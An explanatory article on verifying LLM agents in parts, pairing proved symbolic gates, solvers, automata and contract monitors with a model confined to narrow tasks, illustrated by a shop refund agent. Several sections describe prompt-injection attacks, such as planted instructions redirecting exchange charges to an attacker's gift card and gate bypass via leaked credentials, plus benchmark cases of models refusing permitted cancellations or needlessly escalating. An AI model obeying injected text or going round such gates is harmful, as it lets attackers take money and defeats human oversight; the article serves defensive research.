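# Verifying AI agents in parts: proved symbolic components and narrow tasks for the language model

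## What it means to verify an agent in parts

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text, chooses actions that other software carries out. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise description of what it must do. Nobody can currently do this for a whole LLM agent, because nobody can state and prove how the model behaves on every input. In modular verification, engineers formally verify the ordinary code that decides which actions take effect, confine the model to a narrower task, and combine the two results into a claim about the whole agent. This claim covers one stated property under stated assumptions, so it is weaker than a claim that the agent is safe.

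### The agent and its loop

An agent runs in a loop. The surrounding program sends the model a text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a message or a tool call, which names an operation and supplies its arguments. The program runs the operation, adds the result to the text and sends it back, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) compares two coding tools to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. An ordinary assistant suggests code for a person to run, while GPT-Engineer, an early agent, also runs the code it writes.

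Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The model calls the look-up tool, which returns a price of $80 and an earlier refund of $50 on the same order. The model then calls the payment tool for a refund of $40. If the program executes that call without checking it, the shop will have paid back $90 on an $80 order. The cause could be as ordinary as a misread record or a false total in the customer's message.

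In a modular design, a small piece of ordinary code, the gate, stands between the model and the payment system. Each proposal from the model reaches the gate as a typed action, which is a request in a fixed format with a named operation and arguments of declared kinds. Here the action is `refund(order, amount)`. The gate compares the request with the shop's records and accepts or refuses it. The gate is a symbolic component of the agent, made of explicit rules whose behaviour people can specify and prove.

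### What a proof covers and a test does not

To test the gate, an engineer runs it on chosen cases and checks the results, but even ten thousand correct answers don't guarantee that the next will be correct. Formal verification covers all cases at once. It requires a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must never do), a mathematical description of the system, and a proof that every behaviour of the system as described satisfies the specification.

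*Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models*, a 2025 position paper, gives the example of a car whose owner must never be able to lock the key inside. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a mathematical description of the system as a set of possible moves, each with a condition. One rule let an owner standing near the car with the key leave the key inside even when the door was closed. The researchers then ran a model checker, a tool that explores every state the description can reach, and it found a sequence of moves that ended with the key locked in. In the repaired version, the owner can leave the key inside only while the door is open, and can lock the door only from inside the car or from beside it with the key in hand. This version passed the check, which showed that no sequence of moves in the description could lock the key inside. No amount of testing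 could have shown this, though a tester might well have found the original bad sequence.

Model checking suits systems with finitely many states. Larger systems can be verified by theorem proving, in which people derive the property in logical steps and software checks each step. The same paper cites two examples of systems verified this way, the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert. Theorem proving therefore works on real software, but it requires specialists, and the paper also says that some aspects of a system cannot be formalised.

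The requirement on the refund agent is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. Here, total refunds must never exceed the price of the order. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form. A plan is a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ). A safety property φ is a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and π ⊨ φ means that the plan satisfies the formula. The usual way to prove such a property is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step, such as "for every order, refunds so far do not exceed the amount paid".

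Every proof also relies on a trusted base, which is everything unproved that must work correctly for the proof to hold in practice, such as the compiler that turns the gate's source code into a running program. An assume-guarantee contract states some of these dependencies explicitly. It specifies how a component will behave if its surroundings meet certain conditions. For example, the gate keeps refunds within the price if the database returns the true price and the true total of earlier refunds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes formal verification as a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions". If somebody enters the wrong price in the database, an assumption fails, and the shop can lose money even though the theorem is still true.

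### Why the model itself stays unproved

A proof needs a precisely stated requirement. The gate's requirement fits on one line, but there is no formula for the model's task of understanding a complaint, working out what the shop's terms allow and answering truthfully. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for robots and vehicles. A goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while things that are easy to formalise, such as pixels and neural activations, have no meaning that a requirement could refer to. Natural-language instructions do not solve this problem because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, users tend not to mention the parts of the world that the agent should leave unchanged.

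The range of possible inputs also makes verification difficult. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, calculate that there are 256 raised to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels. An agent's input is text of varying length, and much of it comes from strangers. Anwar and colleagues explain that LLMs keep no explicit separation between instructions and data, so any part of the text can in principle influence the output. A sentence in a customer's email can work as a command, so a proof restricted to well-behaved emails would not cover the ones an attacker writes.

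Existing tools for verifying neural networks typically prove local robustness, meaning that for one particular input x, no change smaller than some ε alters the network's answer. These tools tend to run out of memory as networks get deeper. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit with CoVeNN, which cuts a network into consecutive pieces and verifies them one at a time. Suppose the first piece turns every input that satisfies A into an intermediate value that satisfies I, and the second turns every value that satisfies I into an output that satisfies G. Then the whole network turns every input that satisfies A into an output that satisfies G. The condition I is the guarantee of the first piece and the assumption of the second.

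The hard part is finding a good I. Duong and colleagues work through an example in which a small network has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. The goal is to show that the network's first output always exceeds its second.

- A rough calculation bounds the two intermediate values by ±5 and ±10. The bounds are correct, but too loose for the second piece to yield the goal.
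- CoVeNN samples the first piece, sees values within ±2 and ±4, and tries a guess between the two results: ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot confirm this for the first piece.
- The failed attempt still yields bounds that the verifier can vouch for, ±4 and ±7. These hold for the first piece and are tight enough for the second, which completes the proof.

On seven image networks with 20 robustness properties each, CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, while the best existing verifier, working alone, proved 14. For 42 properties, no tool in the comparison found an answer either way. The largest network had 110 layers and about 706,000 trained parameters. CoVeNN's soundness depends on the soundness of its underlying verifier, so that verifier is part of the trusted base.

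This is a large improvement, but CoVeNN's largest network is still far smaller than a language model. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model, which Anwar and colleagues use to estimate training costs, has 7 billion parameters, about ten thousand times as many, and is small by present standards.

Size may be the lesser obstacle, though. Better ways of dividing up networks could close part of that gap, but the theorems would still be about local robustness, which means that the answer stays the same for inputs close to a given one. They would not show that the answer was right. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a proof that small rewordings of one email never change the refund, which is little help with the next email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems, the most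 capable ones, behave. Its targets for formal verification are AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model, and it lists systems made from smaller verified components among the routes to AI that is safe by design.

### Where the method comes from

Proof by parts began about 45 years ago with programs that run at the same time. Ten processes with a hundred states each have 10²⁰ joint states, too many to examine together. *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, by Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, names easing this "state explosion" as one of the attractions of compositional proof. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), Misra and Chandy specified each process by a pair of assertions. As long as the first has held for the messages exchanged so far, the process must keep the second true through the next message.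 From these pairs they derived invariants of the whole network. Around the same time, Cliff Jones developed "rely" and "guarantee" conditions for programs that interfere with one another through shared memory, and Amir Pnueli brought modular reasoning into temporal logic.

Later work on autonomous machines chose which part of the system to verify. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) chose the decision-making. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) also simplified the agent to make it easier to verify. Its "limited instruction set agent" is simple enough to describe as a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities, so a model checker can examine its decisions before deployment. The theorem assumes that Markov chains also describe the physical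 environment and the agent's communication with humans, which is a strong assumption about humans.

Păsăreanu and colleagues added neural components. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds when the traffic light is red. One contract requires the brakes and vehicle to bring the speed to zero in time whenever the perception signal is "red". The other requires the neural network that produces the signal to label images correctly within input regions that a verifier has checked. Together the contracts guarantee that the car meets the requirement, but only for images inside those regions. For all other images, the car needs a run-time guard that triggers a fail-safe action. Păsăreanu and colleagues allow testing in place of proof for some components, but warn that this yields only empirical guarantees.

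Their case study was a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five numerical inputs and five possible pieces of advice. They proved 177 regions safe, but for 52 of those they ruled out only particular wrong answers. *Compositional Neural Cyber Physical System Verification*, presented in 2026, takes this line of work further by proving safety over unlimited time for a mathematical model of a medical device with a neural controller.

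A collision-avoidance network has only a handful of inputs, and the right answer is known for many of them. Neither is true of an LLM, so the method had to change for LLM agents. In 2024, Anwar and colleagues discussed similar ideas separately but didn't combine them into one argument. In discussing interpretability, they consider structured programs whose individual modules are black-box neural networks "verified in other ways". In discussing security, they ask whether one can design secure systems around LLMs that are not themselves robust. *SoK* (2026), a review of the attack surface of AI agents, combines these ideas into a research direction in which a deterministic, verifiable kernel executes actions, the LLM remains an "untrusted proposer", and the analysis allows for any choice the LLM might output.

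### The argument in numbered premises

The traffic-light proof required a substantial guarantee about the neural network's behavior. Where an LLM agent's safety depends on the gate, the proof requires only that the model return a value of the permitted type, so the parts around the model must ensure safety whichever value it returns.

1. The gate accepts only actions that the policy allows, whatever the model proposes. (The policy is the part of the specification that lays down which actions the agent may take in which states.) Two steps establish this premise: writing a specification that matches what people meant, and proving the gate against it for every possible model output.
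2. The agent can affect the outside world only through the gate. This condition, effect exclusivity, needs a step of its own, which deals with passwords, network access and operating-system permissions as much as with the gate's code.
3. The judgements that remain with the model form a task narrow enough for engineers to bound its errors. The step that narrows the task and measures the errors establishes this.
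4. Therefore a stated property holds of the whole agent, under the assumptions that the first three premises carry with them. The step that combines the guarantees settles how strong the conclusion may be.

In the notation of Dantas and colleagues, the usual question is whether a given plan π satisfies φ. Let G(π) be the actions in π that the gate lets through. The first two premises are instead meant to establish that G(π) ⊨ φ for every π, so nobody has to predict the plan.

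The cap on refunds follows from these two premises alone. It is a boundary property, which means software can decide whether it holds using only the actions, their arguments and recorded state. The gate has no rule for deciding whether the kettle was really broken or whether the reply to the customer is true. Results about those questions depend on the third premise, and they are bounds on an error rate, conditional on how the engineers measured it. A claim about the whole agent can contain both kinds of result, and a careless reader will mistake the second for the first.

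The inference is simple, but its premises are hard to make true of a running system. If the refund agent can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the payment provider's password, it could use the password to bypass the gate. The shop can then lose money even though the theorem about the gate is still true. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system with formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks. They also gave the evidence for seven of the field's nine principal claims their lowest certainty rating. Anyone who builds such an agent today has few complete examples to copy and has to begin by deciding which judgements a gate can make.

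## Dividing the agent between the model and symbolic components

The refund agent may pay back up to $100 on any one order and up to $1,000 a day across all orders, but never more than the customer paid. Part of this job needs a language model, because customers describe broken kettles in their own words. The rest is reading records and adding up amounts, which ordinary code does well. The five main ways to divide such work differ in which component chooses the next action, and therefore in what anyone can prove about that action.

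### Errors that simple rules would catch

Symbolic components take effort to write, and they would be unnecessary if models reliably followed written rules. *LLM-Symbolic Systems* (Winikoff, 2026) tested whether they do, using an easy task and a hard one. In the easy task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 directed an imaginary rescue drone according to a list of priorities. ChatGPT chose correctly in all six situations. Claude failed once, staying with an injured civilian when the list put a newly detected one first. Both models did worse when Winikoff put the list in an unnatural order. With the priorities reversed, exploring came first, but in one situation both models recommended delivering food and water.

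The hard task came from the airline section of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Winikoff read 50 published runs by Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model from Alibaba, and found seven failures. Three were mistakes about the policy:

- The model cancelled a booking that was more than 24 hours old, because it compared the dates and ignored the times.
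- It changed a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids.
- It refused a cancellation that the policy allows.

In two other failures the model needlessly handed over to a human, and in another it seems to have cancelled three flights instead of two. The last may be an error in the benchmark's answers. A few lines of code could have blocked the late cancellation and the forbidden change. A gate could not have fixed the wrongful refusal, because a gate only stops actions and the model had failed to act. The sample is small and probably makes the model look better than it is, since the model passed 86% of these runs but scores 71% on the airline tasks overall.

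Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tried the remedy on the same airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More*. Adding four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that experiment. In 78% of the failures observed in the small model without gates, the tool made a forbidden change without raising an error, and the transcript looked normal.

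Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which checks whether a booking qualifies for cancellation and was right all 161 times it fired. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already check their own preconditions, gates added little. A gate is therefore worth writing when its rule is correct and the tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden request.

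### The model proposes and a gate decides

The refund agent's gate is an example of this design. Trusted code collects the facts that the policy mentions before such a gate checks a typed action. If the gate rejects the action, the program tells the model, which can try something else.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) builds such a gate in Lean 4, a language for both running programs and proving theorems about them. In its retail example, the agent reads text in which an attacker has planted an instruction, and tries to charge the price difference on an exchange to the attacker's gift card. The attacker has also planted a claim that the customer has already agreed. This claim has no effect because the gate takes its facts from the shop's database and its own log of earlier events. The customer has to confirm the exchange on a separate, trusted screen. *LedgerAgent* (2026)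 instead takes its facts from a typed record of what the agent's successful tool calls have returned. This record can go out of date if something else changes the database.

LeanGuard's policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. Writing P, R and F for those that apply to a proposed call c, the gate decides as follows:

allow(c) ⇔ (some p in P holds) ∧ (every r in R holds) ∧ (no f in F holds) ∧ (no rule met an error)

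The last condition makes the gate "fail closed", meaning that it refuses the call when data is missing or malformed. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, so if a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. That is tolerable in an experiment, but it would invalidate a guarantee.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the gate's code allows a call exactly when the formal policy does. The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy forbids, provided that the facts are true and effect exclusivity holds. Their policies for three kinds of customer service have 45 rules for 43 tools, written in 583 lines of Lean. *SAGE* (2026) describes a simpler gate for a simulated household robot, which needed about 250 lines of hand-written rules.

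The model can still make any mistake that the policy doesn't rule out, such as choosing a poor action that the rules allow, doing nothing, or telling the customer something false. On τ²-bench, unguarded agents executed at least 33 tool calls that the Lean policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none. But a second model acting as judge still found breaches of the airline's, shop's or phone company's written policy in 5.6% of guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, but some breaches were to be expected because the Lean rules cover only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

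### The model translates and a solver decides

In this division, the language model turns a request into a formal problem, and a conventional program solves it. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), GPT-4 turned travel requests into constraints for Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying all the constraints. The researchers limited each search to 30 minutes because there were so many possible trips.

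If the solver is correct, any answer it returns meets every constraint as written, and when it reports that no answer exists, the constraints cannot all be met. Neither guarantee covers the model's translation of the request into constraints. If a traveller asks to be home by Friday and the model writes Saturday, the solver can return a plan that meets every constraint but gets the traveller home a day late. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, had the right meaning. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) still found occasional failures in six newer models.

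The solver also needs a description of the world it plans in, including what each action requires and changes. According to *TESS* (2026), classical planners rely heavily on experts for these descriptions, and most systems that combine them with language models still handle only small problems. *DecoVer*, a 2026 system for robot tasks, has the model write the description in parts and checks that each part is well formed and runs. Its success rate was 12.9% higher than that of Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. However, a description that runs can still be wrong about the world.

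A strong reason for choosing this design used to be that symbolic planners planned better than language models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) weakened that case by reporting that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. The remaining reason is the guarantee, but developers can also get one by letting the model write the plan and having code check it.

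*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between the model and Dafny, an automated program verifier. The model writes its plan in a small language, and Dafny checks every path through the plan before any tool runs. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight booking looks up the booking and checks its age but omits the required check that the passenger has not already flown, so Dafny rejects it. Another rule requires every refund to follow a look-up of the same booking, and the refund amount to depend on the result. This prevents the model from inventing a figure, but it does not establish that the model calculated the amount correctly.

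The model that carries out the plan may depart from it, so Soteria also has a gate that checks each call. Across 207 tasks and four models, no executed call broke the formal rules. When the gate refuses a call, the plan also helps by showing the model another permitted way to finish the task.

### The model plans before it reads

This design protects an agent against prompt injection, in which attackers hide commands in the emails and web pages the agent reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action.

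The fullest version is CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, which the design trusts, and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
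4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and its permitted readers, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to an address in the user's request. A malicious calendar entry can change the body of the email, but it cannot add a step or change the recipient, because the program already specifies the steps and the recipient. If the boss's address had to come from an untrusted email, the sender of that email could supply a false address, and only the policy on labels could stop the message.

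*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such agents, contains a noninterference theorem about this separation. The theorem establishes that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted, but it does not cover whether the untrusted values are correct.

Since the whole program exists before any tool runs, engineers can also verify it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues convert it into a finite set of states and run a model checker on rules such as "never isolate a computer from the network without approval from the response team". Their conversion assumes that a loop may stop or continue at any point, so the check covers every possible run but sometimes rejects a safe program.

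The separation also depends on what the quarantined model may return. The privileged model can read a yes or no with little risk, but longer text can contain a new instruction. Willison (2025), who proposed the two-model design in 2023, doubts that even limiting a software function's name to 30 characters would be safe, because an attacker could fit a harmful command into the name.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The difficulty is greatest when the agent has to read something to find out what to do next. *Trident* (2026) found that CaMeL completed few tasks of this kind. In 574 runs the policy blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its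 agents operated a computer from plans written in advance, which included checks on what the screen showed, though dependence on data was still the main limit.

A more basic problem for the refund agent is that the customer's message is both the request and the untrusted text, so planning from it gives no protection against a dishonest customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the plan in advance does not stop injections in the user's own message. For a customer-service chatbot, they suggest either matching each message to a list of permitted requests or deleting the message before the model writes its reply. The list resembles a gate with very few actions.

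### An automaton sets the order and the model writes the content

Some jobs have a fixed procedure with room for free expression at each step. *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents* (Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito, 2025; first circulated in 2024) studies interactive adventure stories with rules such as "the player cannot enter a cave before visiting a market". The rules are written in temporal stream logic, which specifies when a program may call its functions but not what the functions compute. A synthesis tool then builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that satisfies the rules, or reports that none exists.

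In each turn of the story, a model first answers yes-or-no questions about the previous passage, such as whether the player is in a market. The automaton uses the answers and its current state to select an instruction. In a second call, the model writes a passage based on that instruction, the player's request and a summary of the story. The program then shows the passage to the player.

The researchers ran 75 games of 20 turns on each of four tasks. The agent with the automaton followed all the rules in 96% to 98.67% of games, depending on the task. GPT-4 alone did so in 14.67% to 89.33%, and did worst when it had to count the player's safe choices. GPT-4 alone miscounted in 101 of 300 games, while the agent with the automaton never did. The agent with the automaton still broke a rule in nine games, when the model wrote something that did not fit its instruction.

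The automaton is correct by construction, whatever the model writes, but its specification includes assumptions about the model. One assumption is that after the model is told to write a cave scene, the next check will show that the player is in a cave. The proof is therefore an assume-guarantee contract, and a bad passage can violate the assumption.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably count better, but keeping to a procedure still seems to be difficult. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents kept the structure of their own declared plans in only 22% to 45% of runs when nothing enforced it. Enforcing the structure with code raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on a benchmark of software repairs.

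### A planner attaches a check to each subtask

*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system designed mainly to produce better answers. A strong model, the planner, splits a task into subtasks with named inputs and outputs. It also writes checks for each subtask, some as Python code and some as plain-language criteria for another model to apply. A cheaper model carries out the subtasks. If any check fails, the cheaper model tries again, up to three attempts by default. If the last attempt also fails, the planner writes a new plan.

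The comparison below is with the planner's model working alone with the same tools.

| Planner and benchmark | Alone | VeriMAP |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1, questions across several documents | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4.1, hard programming tasks | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.1, Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 41.2% |
| o3, Olympiad mathematics | 58.6% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, questions across several documents | 84.4% | 64.6% |

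One Olympiad problem shows how a check can help. The task is to find a value of x that does not solve (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for any value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the cheaper model answered with both. A Python check then substituted each number into the original equation. At x = −2 the terms cancel and the equation holds for every a, when it should hold for none. The answer failed the check, and the model gave the correct answer, 2, on its next attempt.

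A passed check proves only that the output met that check, and in VeriMAP a model writes the check. With GPT-4.1 as planner, VeriMAP got 58.8% of the Olympiad problems wrong, and its checks accepted wrong answers on 55.4% of all the problems. The checks caught a much larger share of the errors in programming, where running the code tests it directly. Parts that are each correct may also fail to work together. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, plan a separate check on the combined result but left it out of their ten-question pilot. There, checks written as ordinary code produced eight of the nine corrections, and adding a planner to the checks made the results worse.

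### Choosing a design

No study described here builds the same agent in all five ways, so the ratings of flexibility and effort below are rough.

| Design | Guarantee | Flexibility | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on each action | No executed action breaks the formal policy | High: the model may take any permitted action at any time | Moderate: rules for each risky tool |
| Translation and solver | The solution meets the constraints as written | Low: the whole problem needs a formal description | High: experts usually describe the domain |
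| Plan before reading | Untrusted text cannot change the steps or any trusted value | Medium: poor when the text determines the next step | High: a special interpreter and a policy on labels |
| Automaton | Instructions follow the required order, if the assumptions hold | Low for the order, high for the content | Moderate: a specification in temporal logic |
| Checked subtasks | Each accepted output passed its checks | High: the planner adapts to each task | Low for people, but more calls to models |

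A solver suits timetables, routes and budgets, where the main task is to satisfy constraints. Planning before reading any documents suits an assistant that handles strangers' documents for a trusted user. An automaton suits a lesson or an intake interview. Checked subtasks suit research and programming, if someone can correct mistakes before they do harm.

The refund agent needs a gate on the one action that pays out money. Its conversations are unpredictable, but the limits on that action can be calculated with simple sums over the shop's records.

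### The refund agent's typed actions

The model can propose four actions:

- `lookup(order)` returns the items, the price paid and the refunds so far.
- `refund(order, amount)` pays back a positive whole number of cents.
- `reply(text)` sends a message to the customer in the current conversation.
- `escalate(order, reason)` passes the case to a member of staff, with a reason from a fixed list.

The omitted arguments are as important as the listed ones. `refund` has no field for a bank account, because the program always pays the original payment method. No action has a field for the customer's identity, because the program takes it from the login. Even a persuasive message therefore cannot get the model to direct a payment to a stranger's card.

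The gate allows `lookup` and `refund` only for orders that belong to the logged-in customer. Including the new payment, refunds on an order must not exceed the price paid or $100, whichever is lower, and the day's refunds must not exceed $1,000. For the $80 kettle with an earlier refund of $50, the gate rejects another $40 but would normally accept $30. If the shop has already paid out $980 in refunds that day, the gate also rejects the $30, and the model can escalate the case. A customer with a broken $250 lamp can get at most $100 from the agent and needs a member of staff for the rest.

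The model still decides whether to accept a customer's claim, how much to offer within the limits and what to write in the reply. It can refuse an honest customer or promise a refund that the gate will block. It can also accept a false claim, and a group of dishonest customers with enough orders could take the full $1,000 every day without breaking any of the gate's rules.

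## Writing the specification and checking that it says what was meant

The refund agent's limits are so far written only in English, and a proof requires them as formulas. A mistake in translating them can survive every later step. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model checker working from a wrong formula can report no violation in an unsafe plan.

### Properties that a gate can enforce

A gate can enforce a boundary property, such as the cap on refunds, because the action and the records settle it. It cannot enforce a content property, which depends on what the model's output means. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, count unauthorised network access, irreversible payments and the destruction of files as boundary failures, and leave truthfulness and manipulation to other methods. One goal often has a part of each kind:

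| Boundary property | Content property |
|---|---|
| The agent sends a message after every refund | The message states the refund correctly |
| The agent escalates a case only with a reason from the fixed list | The reason it gives is the true one |
| The agent emails only approved addresses | Its emails do not manipulate their readers |
| The agent reads files only in its own folder | Its summary of a file is accurate |

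Engineers can sometimes turn a content property into a boundary property by redesigning the action. When the model writes the confirmation message itself, nobody can prove that the amount in it is right. The amount would be easy to verify if the model could only choose an action such as `confirm(order)` and ordinary code filled in the amount from the shop's records, though the message would sound stiffer.

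Because a gate can only refuse actions, rules about what must never happen suit it better than rules about what must eventually happen.

### Three forms of rule

The simplest rule is a condition on one action, such as "the order must belong to the logged-in customer". The gate needs only the call and the current records to check it.

An invariant over recorded state limits the combined effect of a series of actions. Under the daily limit of $1,000, for example, the gate may allow a call in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon. The engineer states the invariant first, then works out what the gate must check before each action to keep it true.

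A temporal rule concerns the order of actions. Suppose the model escalates an order for a broken lamp to a member of staff and then refunds it. The shop may pay twice, so it wants a rule that the agent makes no refund on an order after escalating it. Temporal logic uses G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "next" and U for "until". With ¬ for "not", the rule for each order is G(escalate → G ¬refund).

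A common pattern is G(trigger → F response), which means "always, if the trigger happens, the response eventually happens". If the trigger is a refund and the response is a message, the agent must write to the customer at some point after every refund. F sets no deadline. If the engineer replaces F with X, the message must be the agent's next action.

Some temporal rules reduce to conditions on a single action if the gate keeps a suitable record. For example, if the gate marks an order as escalated, it can enforce the rule about the lamp by checking for that mark. But the record has to be stored between actions. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) write their rules in Cedar, an Amazon Web Services policy language that keeps no memory between requests, and leave rules about the order of actions to future work.

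### Contracts over a sequence of tool calls

ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks temporal rules directly. Each rule is an assume-guarantee contract. In one of their examples, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The software treats each formula as an automaton that reads the agent's actions one at a time, and no language model takes part in the checking. At every point in a session, a contract has one of three verdicts:

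- **IDLE**: the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- **FAIL**: the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
- **ACTIVE**: neither has failed for good, though the agent may still owe an action.

Suppose a contract allows refunds of up to $42 after an approval. If the agent proposes $50, no later action can repair the breach, so the verdict is FAIL and the monitor blocks the call before any money moves. If a contract instead requires a confirmation after each refund, it stays ACTIVE after the refund until the session ends, because the agent could still send the confirmation. ContrAgent then reminds the agent to send it. If the agent does nothing, the verdict becomes FAIL, but the refund has already been paid.

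Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven fields, such as banking and hotels. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

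The prompted agent's completion rate on permitted tasks fell from 87% for procedures with one or two constraints to 18% for those with ten or more. On a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate on that model fell to 68%, because a gate does not make an agent more capable. However, SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit graphs of conditions, so these results are weak evidence about rules that exist only as prose.

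The failures mostly came from what the contracts left out. In recorded SOPBench runs where an agent had broken a procedure, the contracts caught 75.1% of the breaches. Giving the checker perfect knowledge of the most influential fact raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to missing rules. In a replay of prompt-injection attacks on 22 models, the contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that got through, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some of these worked entirely through the content of the agent's reply.

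A rule can also be formally correct and still leave people unsure whether they meant it. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the field. When Xiao and colleagues also required every run to satisfy every contract, the figure fell to zero in all three fields. Nearly all the successful runs had broken one rule, which forbids sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19%. The rule is in the written policies, but an airline would have to decide whether breaking it matters.

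### How often models translate rules correctly

A language model helped write ContrAgent's contracts, and people inspected them before use. Whether people could skip this inspection depends on how often models translate ordinary language into the right formula.

The range of 24.8% to 34.2% that Dantas and colleagues report comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). They asked GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 to describe planning problems in PDDL. The problems came from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. GPT-4o scored 24.8% with no examples to learn from, and the largest Gemma 2 model scored 34.2% after training on the task. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, so most of the wrong ones passed both checks. In many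 of the errors, the models added object types that these versions of the toy worlds do not use, probably because other published versions do.

Newer models have exceeded those figures. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran about 60 Planetarium tasks through a loop that returns errors to the model and allows two repairs. GPT-5.5 reached 93% without an example and 98% with one, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100% with and without one. Most of these successes came on the first attempt. The benchmark has been public since 2024, so the models may have seen parts of it in training, but that alone is unlikely to explain an improvement this large.

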